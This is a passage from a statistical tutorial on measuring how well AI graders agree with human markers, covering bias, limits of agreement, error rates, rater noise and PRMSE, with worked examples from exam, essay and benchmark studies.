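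*Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions* relies on significance tests instead. The median grade was 75 from OpenAI's o1 model and 62.5 from the human grader, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). But a difference of 12.5 could change a student's grade in most marking systems, and a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small to detect it.

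Applying the ±10% tolerance to the other studies gives a rough comparison. For AlGhamdi's exam, the tolerance would be 2 marks, and the AI's upper limit of agreement is about equal to it at +2.01. The confidence interval for that limit runs from 1.46 to 2.56, so 20 scripts are too few to tell whether the grader passes. With the original bias of 1.13 and the same spread, the limit would be about 2.5 and the grader would fail. The graders of abstracts and research articles fail by a wide margin.

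A tolerance for exams should also account for the grade boundaries. On AlGhamdi's exam, students needed 10 marks to pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. Suppose AlGhamdi would give a script 9 marks. If the differences are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation both equal to 0.68, there is a 32% chance that the AI would give it at least 10. With a mean of 1.13 and the same standard deviation, the chance is 58%.

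Claude Code had instructions to flag any total within two marks of a grade boundary for human review. Because the boundaries are only three or four marks apart, this rule covers every total from 8 to 19. Claude Code flagged 46 of the 60 scripts for at least one reason, and AlGhamdi checked every grade report, flagged or not. Two marks is about the right width given the limits of agreement, but it leaves very few grades for the AI to decide alone.

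Graders can also give similar average grades but have different pass rates. In the Linux exam, GPT-5.2 with the rubric gave students a mean final grade of 5.40 out of 10, compared with the instructors' 5.41. But GPT-5.2 failed 37.9% of the students, while the instructors failed 42.5% on average.

### Ranking and level

Some AI graders give scores that are too high or too low overall but still rank the answers in roughly the right order. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade business documents written by employees of the retailer Gap in an experiment on ways of working with AI. Two trained human raters also scored 61 of the documents. On one task, with a maximum of 22 points, the AI's average was 13.8 and the humans' was 9.6. On another, with a maximum of 20, the averages were 17.3 and 11.8. Overall, the AI's scores were 4.9 points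 higher on average, but their rank correlation with the human averages was 0.79 on the first task and 0.58 on the second.

The experiment subtracted one group of employees' average score from the other's, so the AI's bias cancels out if it inflates both groups' scores equally. The bias did not differ significantly between the groups, although 61 documents are too few to rule out a modest difference. If a school used the same grader with a fixed pass mark, the bias would not cancel out.

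Generous grading can also make the ranking less accurate if it pushes scores to the top of the scale. On the second task, GPT-4o-mini gave full marks to 68% of the documents, so its scores could not distinguish among those documents. The human raters' average of 11.8 suggests they saw plenty of room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini's tied scores may be one reason the rank correlation was lower on that task.

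Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues chose a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences between graders, arguing that a constant offset is easy to correct by addition but a faulty ranking is not. Jade and Yartsev report an ICC of 0.09 when the offset is penalised and 0.27 when it isn't. ChatGPT's harsher marking therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and adding 1.34 marks to every score would still leave ChatGPT mostly disagreeing with the expert about which answers were better. AlGhamdi's correlation of 0.97 suggests that the offset accounted for much more of the disagreement in that study.

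### One human grader or several

The studies by AlGhamdi and by Jade and Yartsev each used a single human grader, so neither measured whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more closely than the AI did.

Human graders agreed much more closely in some studies than in others. The three Linux instructors had an ICC of 0.95 and differed by an average of 0.028 marks per question. The best AI grader differed from them by an average of 0.100 marks, more than three times as much. Farach and colleagues' human raters had an ICC of only 0.47. Liu and colleagues' reviewers had ICCs from 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, so their disagreement probably accounts for some of the width of the limits of agreement in that study.

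A single grader may also be inconsistent. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three people marked 902 answers from medical exams. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more) of 0.90 to 0.92. When they marked answers a second time, one grader's kappa against their own earlier marks was only 0.85. A study in which one person marks each answer once cannot measure this inconsistency.

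It would help if researchers reported limits of agreement for human graders next to the AI's, as the body-image study does. For ratings of perception, the limits were −1.60 to +2.16 for the human raters and −0.42 to +1.45 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had a larger bias (0.52 versus 0.28) but much less scatter.

Even when human graders agree closely, the sign of a small bias can depend on which one is used as the reference. The three Linux instructors gave average final grades of 5.33, 5.36 and 5.54. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.40, so it would appear slightly generous compared with the first instructor alone and slightly harsh compared with the third.

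## When the bias depends on the answers being graded

Gemini 3 Pro graded conference abstracts too leniently and answers about Linux commands slightly too harshly. A different set of answers can change the bias even if the grader's behaviour stays the same, and this is an easily overlooked cause, among several, of such reversals. The effect is easiest to calculate for pass/fail verdicts.

### The bias of a pass rate

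A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-accept rate, $f$, is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false-reject rate, $r$, is the share of right answers that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of all the answers is right, the grader's pass rate is $(1-r)\theta + f(1-\theta)$, a relation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in terms of sensitivity ($1-r$) and specificity ($1-f$). Subtracting the true pass rate $\theta$ leaves the bias:

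$$\text{bias} = f(1-\theta) - r\theta = f - (f+r)\,\theta$$

As the share of right answers, $\theta$, rises from 0 to 1, the bias falls in a straight line from $+f$ to $-r$. It stays constant only if the grader never makes a mistake. If both error rates, $f$ and $r$, are above zero, the bias changes sign at $\theta = f/(f+r)$.

Suppose a grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. Its pass rate is 7.5 percentage points too high when half the answers are right and 3.75 points too low when 95% are right. The bias is zero when 80% are right.

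The distortion can be much larger in relative terms when one kind of item is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines this for AI labels of posts that break a platform's rules. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the AI catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless posts, it reports a rate of 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate. If more than about 9% of posts broke a rule, the same AI would underestimate the rate.

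The number of each kind of error in a study doesn't show which error rate is higher. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as graders, and 60–65% of the errors made by the best three were acceptances of a wrong answer. If 80% of the answers had been wrong, those graders would still have been more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. To calculate $f$ and $r$, readers also need the numbers of right and wrong answers.

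### A test with error-free labels

Most studies can only estimate the two error rates roughly because their reference labels contain mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by constructing the answers. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu assembled 210 answers from random subsets of the sentences stating those claims. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic that stated something else. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every checklist line.

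Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. It was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist lines, almost always because it accepted a claim that the answer didn't make. It accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. For example, it credited one answer about refrigerators with a claim about an expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

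The formula gives the bias per checklist line, so the bias of a ten-line total is ten times as large. The 180 answers contained 5.51 of the ten claims on average, which gives

$$10 \times (0.104 \times 0.449 - 0.001 \times 0.551) = 0.46$$

Zhu also observed an average leniency of 0.46 points. This match does not test the formula, because both figures come from the same verdicts. The formula makes a new prediction only for other answers. If the error rates stayed the same, the grader would be 0.83 points too generous to answers containing 20% of the claims, but only about 0.1 points too generous to those containing 90%.

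This is a proportional bias. In the straight-line model behind the Bland–Altman analysis, this grader has $\alpha = 10f = 1.04$ and $\beta = 1 - f - r = 0.895$. Any checklist grader with constant error rates above zero has a $\beta$ below 1, so subtracting a constant cannot fully correct its bias. Subtracting 0.46 from each of this grader's scores would still give weak answers too many points and strong ones too few.

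The false-accept rate of 10.4% is an average over checklist lines whose rates differ widely. The 85 errors fell on 34 of the 130 lines, and the five worst lines accounted for 25 of the errors. Another set of questions could therefore have a quite different rate. Zhu's 95% interval allows for this by resampling whole questions and runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, so the predicted leniency of 0.83 points could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2.

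The grader gave no usable verdict on 30 of the 210 answers. These came from only three questions, two of which had no usable verdicts at all. With a pass mark of five claims, the grader made the right pass/fail decision on 92.8% of the answers it scored. That drops to 79.5% of all 210 if each unusable output counts as an error.

### Error rates that change with the answers

Predictions like these assume that the grader's error rates stay the same when the mix of answers changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise treats the share of right answers as a property of the dataset and the error rates as a property of the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that using such rates to correct the pass rate of a new mix of answers requires the verdicts to depend only on whether the answer is right.

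Real graders can break this condition. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. Its error rate was 2.3% for MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. The prompt can also change the ratio of misses to false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the model Fanar missed about 14 violations for each false alarm with one prompt and 20 with another. When the prompt included examples, it missed about five.

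Changing error rates are a particular problem when a study compares two systems. If the grader has the same error rates for both, the difference between their pass rates is

$$p_1 - p_2 = (1 - f - r)(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

With the 20% and 5% error rates from the earlier example, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 7.5. The comparison understates the gap but still favours the better system. If the error rates differ between the systems, the measured difference can have the wrong sign. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example in which each measured rate could be off by five points, so a difference could be off by ten. Of three observed differences, about +2, +7 and −17 points, only the last would be certain to have the right sign.

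### Consistency without correct labels

Zhu's main subject was a group of statistics that people can calculate from a grader's verdicts alone. One of them, KR-20, measures internal consistency, which is how far the lines of a checklist rise and fall together from one answer to the next. If a share $p_j$ of the answers meets line $j$, and the totals over $K$ lines have variance $s^2$, then

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

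If the lines were independent, $s^2$ would equal the sum above it and KR-20 would be zero. On Zhu's answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore also have scored 0.52, so someone who read KR-20 as the grader's reliability might reject even a perfect grader.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as Zhu widened the range of quality. The two values on the real data were nearly equal partly by luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the grader's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again.

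ISO's technical report *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) describes five methods for single pass/fail verdicts, which ISO 5725 does not cover. One method replaces repeatability with "accordance", the probability that two results from the same laboratory are identical, and reproducibility with "concordance", the same probability for results from two different laboratories.

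For example, if one grader configuration passes a borderline answer on 70% of runs, its accordance for that answer is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. A grader that passes a wrong answer every time has a perfect accordance of 1. The ISO report also covers sensitivity and specificity, which would reveal that mistake, but you need correct labels to calculate them.

### Regressing the differences on features of the answers

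Length, style and authorship should usually not affect a score except through the quality of the answer. The ISO trueness experiment simply excludes methods with this kind of interference, but someone grading essays has to measure it. The simplest way is to regress the differences between the AI's scores and the reference labels on the features in question:

$$D_k = b_0 + b_1 L_k + b_2 M_k + e_k$$

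Here $D_k$ is the AI's score for answer $k$ minus its reference label, and $L_k$ is the answer's length, in standard deviations from the average. $M_k$ is 1 if the grader's own model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The intercept $b_0$ is the bias for answers of average length by other authors. The other coefficients show how much the bias increases for longer answers and for answers written by the grader's own model.

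Regressing the differences on length alone can produce a false length effect because it leaves out the true score. In Zhu's data, longer answers contained more of the claims (the correlation was 0.63), and the grader was less generous to answers with more claims. This regression would therefore give a coefficient of about −0.14 points even if the grader ignored length. Adding the reference labels as a predictor removes the false effect when the labels are exact, as Zhu's were. If the labels contain random errors, adding them creates the same false slope as plotting the differences against the reference.

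Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, model the scores themselves instead of the differences. In simplified form, with $G = +1$ for the AI grader and −1 for the human, and $A = +1$ for answers by model A and −1 for answers by model B, the equation is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 GA$$

The AI's score minus the human's is then $2\beta_1 + 2\beta_3 A$. The term $\beta_2$, a difference in quality that both graders' scores reflect, cancels out. This leaves the AI's general leniency, $\beta_1$, and the interaction $\beta_3$, which measures how much more the AI favours model A than the human does. The separation matters for claims of self-preference, since a grader may give its own model's answers higher marks because they are better.

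The full framework treats each score as a band on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the boundaries between the bands, so the step from 9 to 10 can differ in size from the step from 5 to 6. Its coefficients are in log-odds, so analysts must convert them into marks before comparing them with a tolerance. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method only on simulated data. In one example, graders appeared to agree less than chance would predict, but agreement rose substantially after the analysis removed each grader's general severity.

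Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, applied a related model, called Bridge, to real ratings. It assumes that the AI's hidden score is a rescaled version of the human one plus an effect for each feature:

$$Z_{\text{AI}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

The researchers first estimated the probability that each AI grader would give each possible score, using either the model's token probabilities or 50 repeated gradings, and converted these probabilities into $Z_{\text{AI}}$. They then regressed the human ratings on $Z_{\text{AI}}$ and the features to estimate the values of $\gamma$. They tested whether each $\gamma$ was zero, adjusting for the large number of tests.

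Six AI graders judged 2,780 responses from BigGen Bench, a collection of rated model outputs, and 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. In both datasets, all six gave longer answers lower scores than people did, after allowing for the other features. In the Chatbot Arena data, the AI graders also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text than people did.

A negative length effect in Bridge may mean only that people like long answers more than the AI graders do, not that the graders dislike them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and formatting, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

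Part of the effect could also be an artefact, since Bridge's equation has no term for item-specific error. Suppose people prefer longer answers because those answers tend to be better, and the AI's score is the human score plus random error on each answer. Because the AI's score is then an imperfect guide to the human rating, length helps to predict that rating, and this appears in the model as an AI bias against length. In a linear version where quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 and the errors have the same variance as quality, the estimated length effect is −0.67 although the true effect is zero.

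Bridge's results are compatible with this explanation. In both datasets, GPT-4.1-nano had the largest length effect and the much more capable GPT-4.1 had the smallest. But a real bias that is stronger in weaker models would produce the same pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects, and warn that a misspecified model could distort them.

Experiments that change an answer's length avoid this problem, and their results vary by model. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models preferred the longer answer (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model but about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. By contrast, Norman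 and colleagues measured length bias on MT-Bench and found less than 0.011 in all 21 models, but warned against assuming the same for other rubrics or tasks. These figures come from measures that are too different to combine, so a developer has to test the particular grader and task.

### Stable verdicts and changes in content

Tests of length bias check that a score stays the same when it should, so a grader that gave every answer the same score would pass all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether verdicts change when an answer's content changes.

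Seven AI graders judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made neutral edits to some claims, changing only the format, tone or word order. Other edits exaggerated the claim, for example by removing "may" or extending a result from one group of people to everyone. Three human annotators, who didn't know which sentence was the original, decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. After this check, 96 neutral edits and 246 exaggerations remained.

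On average, the graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the exaggerations. They changed it on 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as by replacing "some" with "all", but on 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the exaggerations, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%.

The study used a threshold to convert each grader's numerical score into a verdict, so a grader could lower its score for an exaggerated claim without changing its verdict. The 31.9% may therefore understate how much the scores responded. Even so, the bias of a grader that gives exaggerated claims full credit will depend on how often students exaggerate. A comparison with human marks on a set of cautious essays might show no bias.

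The annotators disagreed too often about whether padding and elaboration left an answer's meaning unchanged, so Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of edit. Much of the early padding, such as "as is well known", added a claim, so in an experiment on length, a grader that changes its score for a padded answer is not always making a mistake.

The scatter of the scores, like the bias, can depend on the answers being graded. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people with 17 small open-weight models on 1,600 news summaries. It measured how far the ratings of each summary were from those predicted by its overall quality and the raters' severity. The correlation between people and AI graders was 0.37 for the quality of the summaries but only 0.15 for these deviations. The AI graders had more trouble than people with factual consistency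 and less with coherence. Where the scatter differs like this between criteria, one pair of limits of agreement for all of them will be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

### Errors that cancel out or are too rare to show

An average bias near zero is compatible with a great many mistakes. The three graders in the table all have a bias of exactly zero when 80% of the answers are right:

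| False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Wrong verdicts when 80% are right | Bias when 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 1.6% | +1.5 points |
| 20% | 5% | 8% | +7.5 points |
| 40% | 10% | 16% | +15 points |

The catalogue judge showed the same cancellation on a smaller scale. It made 24 errors, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports a net effect of only −0.04 on the measured rate.

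Biases can also cancel between groups of answers. Suppose a grader gives long essays 3 marks too many and short ones 3 marks too few, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. If the differences within each group have a standard deviation of 2 marks, the overall mean difference is zero and the limits of agreement are about ±7.1. These wide limits show that the grader and the labels disagree, but not that length is the reason. If length were unrelated to quality, the usual Bland–Altman plot would show only scatter with no clear trend. Plotting the differences against length would reveal the problem.

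When defects are rare, a grader can miss most of them with little effect on the average. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge, deployed on a system that handles customers' transactions, that detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If 2% of conversations contained a defect and a judge caught one in five of them, with no false alarms, its estimate of the defect-free share would be only 1.6 percentage points too high.

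Tang and Qu (2026) measured this problem directly in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label stating which is acceptable. They used 348 English pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each judged by about 20 people. For 19 of the pairs (5.5%), at most half of the people chose the sentence labelled acceptable.

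Three AI models also chose the more natural sentence in each pair. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person found 47%. Because people rejected few labels, a program that always endorsed the benchmark's label would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs and find none of the rejected ones.

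The average bias would not have shown this either. GPT-6 Luna's results imply that it flagged about four fifths as many pairs as people rejected, so its estimate of the share of good labels would be only about one percentage point too high. However, it missed 83% of the pairs that people rejected, and most of the pairs it flagged were ones that people had not rejected.

A rejected label may not be faulty, because people may disagree about dialect or the task. The contrast was also weaker in a larger set of Quebec French pairs, where the AI models found 38% to 46% of the rejected labels and one person found 50%. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models found more of the rejected labels in both languages but also raised more false alarms.

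Tang and Qu's main AI filter tended to raise false alarms on pairs that other language models got wrong. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten other models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs the filter flagged than on the rest. Removing every flagged pair raised these models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. Cleaning a benchmark this way would therefore make it easier for the models it is supposed to test.

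Measuring how many faults a grader misses requires a sample with enough faults in it. With 19 rejected pairs, a detection rate of 17% is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. A random sample would need about 1,800 pairs to include 100 rejected ones, so deliberately collecting or constructing faulty items is usually more practical, as Zhu did with missing claims.

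## The effect of random error in the reference labels

Zhu's labels were correct by construction, but most reference labels are human judgements, and two competent examiners often give the same essay different marks. Random error in the labels widens the limits of agreement, just as the AI grader's own errors do. A study needs more than one human rating per answer to separate the two sources of error.

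### The variance of the differences

Suppose a study averages $k$ reruns of one grader configuration and compares the result with the average of $n$ human ratings. For one answer, the difference is

$$D = b + I + \bar{E} - \bar{L}$$

Here $b$ is the configuration's bias, $I$ is its item-specific error and $\bar{E}$ is the average of the $k$ rerun errors. The last term, $\bar{L}$, is the average of the $n$ raters' errors, where a rater's error is the distance between that person's mark and the average mark that all suitable raters would give. A constant bias adds nothing to the spread. If the other terms are independent, their variances add, and averaging divides the last two:

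$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \sigma_I^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_L^2}{n}$$

The raters' random errors average zero, so they make the mean difference less certain but leave its expected value at $b$. This holds only if the errors are also independent from one answer to the next. If one strict examiner marks every essay, the strictness shifts the mean difference instead of widening the limits of agreement.

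For example, suppose the AI grader's errors, including both item-specific and rerun error, have a standard deviation of 1 mark, and a single rater's errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks. With one rater per answer, the differences have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the limits of agreement are $1.96\sqrt{5}$, or 4.4 marks, either side of the mean difference. Averaging the labels of four raters reduces the variance to 1 + 4/4 = 2 and the limits to 2.8 marks either side.

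| Raters per answer | Limits for this grader | Limits for a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 | ±3.9 |
| 2 | ±3.4 | ±2.8 |
| 4 | ±2.8 | ±2.0 |
| 10 | ±2.3 | ±1.2 |
| Exact labels | ±2.0 | 0 |

With a single rater, the two graders are hard to tell apart. An exam board with a tolerance of 3 marks would reject both, even though the first is usually within 2 marks of the raters' long-run average and the second always matches it.

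Averaging repeated runs of the AI grader barely narrows the limits of agreement. If the grader's error has a standard deviation of 1 mark, with an item-specific component of 0.8 and a component of 0.6 that varies between runs, unlimited reruns would narrow the one-rater limits only from ±4.4 to ±4.2 marks. Adding a second rater instead would narrow them to ±3.4.

### Splitting the peak-flow differences

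The peak-flow data allow this split because each person used both meters twice. The difference between two readings from the same meter has twice the variance of a single reading's error. Bland and Altman found that these differences had standard deviations of 21.6 l/min for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini meter. The error variances of single readings are therefore $21.6^2/2 = 233$ and $28.2^2/2 = 398$, which add up to 631, equivalent to a standard deviation of 25. The differences between the two meters had a standard deviation of 38.8 and so a variance of 1,505:

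$$1505 = \underbrace{631}_{\text{repeat error}} + \underbrace{874}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Repeat error explains 42% of the variance. The rest, with a standard deviation of about 30 l/min, comes from differences between the meters for particular people that persist when those people blow again. This corresponds to an AI grader's item-specific error. Even with many readings per person, the limits would still be about ±58 l/min, far outside a tolerance of 10 l/min.

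Seventeen people are too few to estimate reliably how much of the variance comes from repeat error. One person's two readings on the mini meter were 364 and 460, and the squared difference between them makes up more than two thirds of that meter's total. Bland and Altman suspected a faulty measurement but kept the pair. Without that person, repeat error would explain 27% of the variance instead of 42%.

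They also describe the opposite mistake. When they averaged each person's two readings per meter, the standard deviation of the differences fell to 33.2, which understates the spread for a doctor who will take only one reading. Adding back the error that averaging had removed gives 37.7. Jade and Yartsev's five-session averages understated the spread for a single ChatGPT grading in the same way.

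For essays, the repeat ratings should come from different people. If the same person marks an essay twice, the difference between the marks measures only that person's inconsistency. Any personal opinion of the essay that affects both marks equally would stay in the remainder and add to the AI grader's apparent error.

### False proportional bias

Noisy labels can also make an unbiased grader appear to have a proportional bias, as the choice of horizontal axis for a Bland–Altman plot illustrated. Suppose the grader's expected score is $\alpha + \beta x$ for an answer with true score $x$. A line that predicts the grader's scores from the labels does not have an expected slope of $\beta$. Taffé and colleagues give the formula for a single reference measurement, and with $n$ raters it becomes

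$$b_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\beta}{1 + \sigma_L^2/(n\sigma_x^2)}$$

This flattening of the slope is called attenuation. If the standard deviation is 10 for the true scores and 5 for a single rater's errors, a grader with $\beta = 1$ will have an observed slope of 0.80 with one rater and 0.94 with four. Attenuation can also hide a bias. With one rater, a grader that exaggerates the differences between essays by 25% would have an observed slope of exactly 1.

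The factor of 0.80 is the reliability of the labels, the share of their variance that comes from true scores. Dividing the observed slope by the reliability removes the attenuation. Repeat ratings can be used to estimate the reliability. Without them, as Taffé and colleagues point out, the analyst must rely on outside information such as other studies. This is risky for essays because reliability, like correlation, depends on the range of scores in the sample.

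Deming regression is an alternative that allows for errors in both sets of scores. The analyst has to supply $\lambda$, the error variance of the AI grader divided by that of the labels. If $S_{yy}$ and $S_{xx}$ are the variances of the AI's scores and the labels, and $S_{xy}$ is their covariance, the estimated slope is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{S_{yy} - \lambda S_{xx} + \sqrt{(S_{yy} - \lambda S_{xx})^2 + 4\lambda S_{xy}^2}}{2S_{xy}}$$

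If the grader is unbiased and its errors also have a standard deviation of 5, both variances are 125 and the covariance is 100. The correct ratio, $\lambda = 1$, then gives a slope of 1.

Estimating the grader's error from reruns alone can give the wrong ratio, because reruns don't capture item-specific error. If the rerun error has a standard deviation of only 1 and the rest of the grader's error is item-specific, the analyst would use $\lambda = 1/25$ and get a slope of 1.23. An unbiased grader would then seem to exaggerate the differences between weak and strong essays. Dividing by the reliability is safer for AI graders because it requires only the label noise, which a second set of ratings can measure.

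### Measuring how well a grader predicts the true score

Educational testing has a statistic that makes a similar adjustment to the grader's overall error. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which builds on work that the statistician Shelby Haberman published in 2008. If $M$ is the machine's score and $T$ the true score,

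$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

A perfect grader has a PRMSE of 1. A value of 0 means the grader's scores are no closer to the true scores than if every answer had received the average mark, and a negative value means they are further away.

Nobody can observe $T$, but its variance and the grader's squared error can be estimated by subtraction. When two raters have scored every answer, the calculation has four steps:

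1. Take half the mean squared difference between the two raters' scores. This estimates $\sigma_L^2$.
2. Take the mean squared difference between the machine's scores and the average human ratings, and subtract $\sigma_L^2/2$.
3. Take the variance of the average human ratings, and subtract $\sigma_L^2/2$.
4. Divide the second result by the third, and subtract the ratio from 1.

In the example with error standard deviations of 1 and 2, suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 3. The PRMSE is then 0.89 against either one rater or the average of four. Without the adjustment for rater error, the same calculation gives 0.62 and 0.80, respectively.

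Loukina and colleagues checked this on 10,000 simulated responses. They compared one scoring system with many pairs of raters, drawn from groups in which the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The unadjusted statistic varied from 0.43 to 0.71, although the system's scores never changed. The PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

The recommended minimum for this method is 1,000 double-scored answers, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 answers and poor raters, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Most Bland–Altman studies of AI graders are much too small for it, including the one with 160 conference abstracts. The method also assumes that rater errors are random and do not depend on the answer or its true score, which is doubtful at the ends of a short scale.

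PRMSE is a poor detector of bias. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, write it as

$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \rho^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between machine and true scores, $\delta$ is the bias in standard deviations of the true score, and $\gamma$ equals 1 when the machine's scores have the ideal spread. Because $\delta$ is squared, small biases almost disappear. When the researchers shifted the scores on one English-test question by 0.175 standard deviations, the PRMSE fell only from 0.986 to 0.955. On an exam where true scores have a standard deviation of 12 marks, that shift would be 2 marks, enough to fail some students. A study should therefore report the mean difference as well.

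PRMSE also has no accepted pass mark. Two altered versions of that question's scores had similar values, 0.68 and 0.66, but on a shortened test, one version placed 98.7% of students at the same performance level as human scoring would have, and the other only 92.2%.

Researchers have started to use the statistic for language models. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside weighted kappa for four models that graded Massachusetts school tests. The models agreed substantially with human raters in mathematics and science, but their results in English varied.

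### MedSkillAudit

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to attempt the split on a real AI grader. The grader assesses "skills", reusable packages of instructions and sometimes code that help AI agents with medical research. A script checks each package, then an agent based on Claude runs it on several test inputs and scores it out of 100. Some faults, such as frequent crashes or invented citations, lead to rejection regardless of the other scores. Two experts independently scored 75 skills, 15 in each of five categories, and the average of their scores served as the consensus.

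The system scored 1.4 points below the consensus on average, with limits of agreement of −29.0 to +26.2. A skill that the experts rated 72, about the average, could therefore score anywhere from 43 to 98. That range covers all four release decisions, from "reject" (below 60) to "production ready" (85 or more).

Those limits imply a standard deviation of 14.1, but the text gives 14.8. The calculations below use 14.8 because it fits the paper's other statistics better. It would give limits of −30.4 to +27.6.

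The paper does not give the signed differences between the experts, but it does give their sizes. The absolute differences had a mean of 13.8 points and a standard deviation of 12.4, so the mean squared difference was $13.8^2 + 12.4^2 = 344$. Half of this, 172, estimates one expert's error variance, and a quarter, 86, estimates that of the two-expert average. The variance of the differences between system and consensus then splits as follows:

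$$14.8^2 = 219 = \underbrace{86}_{\text{expert noise}} + \underbrace{133}_{\text{grader's own error}}$$

Expert noise accounts for about 39% of the variance, and the grader's own error has a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. Even a perfect grader would have had limits of agreement of about ±18 points. The estimate of expert noise may be too high. If one expert was consistently stricter, part of the 344 comes from a constant gap that does not widen the limits, and the grader's own error would be larger than 11.5 points.

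Hou and colleagues instead emphasise that the system's ICC with the consensus (0.449) was higher than the ICC between the two experts (0.300). The two ICCs are not directly comparable, because the consensus averages two experts' scores and is less noisy than either expert's scores alone.

In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) works out the agreement to expect instead. If one rater's scores have reliability $\rho_1$ and the average of two raters' scores has reliability $\rho_2$, a grader as noisy as a single rater should reach an agreement of about $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$ with that average, and a perfect grader should reach about $\sqrt{\rho_2}$. Uto derives these ceilings for weighted kappa, but they should hold approximately for this kind of ICC.

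With $\rho_1 = 0.300$, the reliability of the average is $0.6/1.3 = 0.46$. We would therefore expect a third expert's agreement with the consensus to be about 0.37, and a perfect grader's to be about 0.68. The system's 0.449 lies between these values, but its 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.61, and the interval for the experts' 0.300 runs from 0.08 to 0.49. These intervals are too wide to show that the system did better than a third expert would have.

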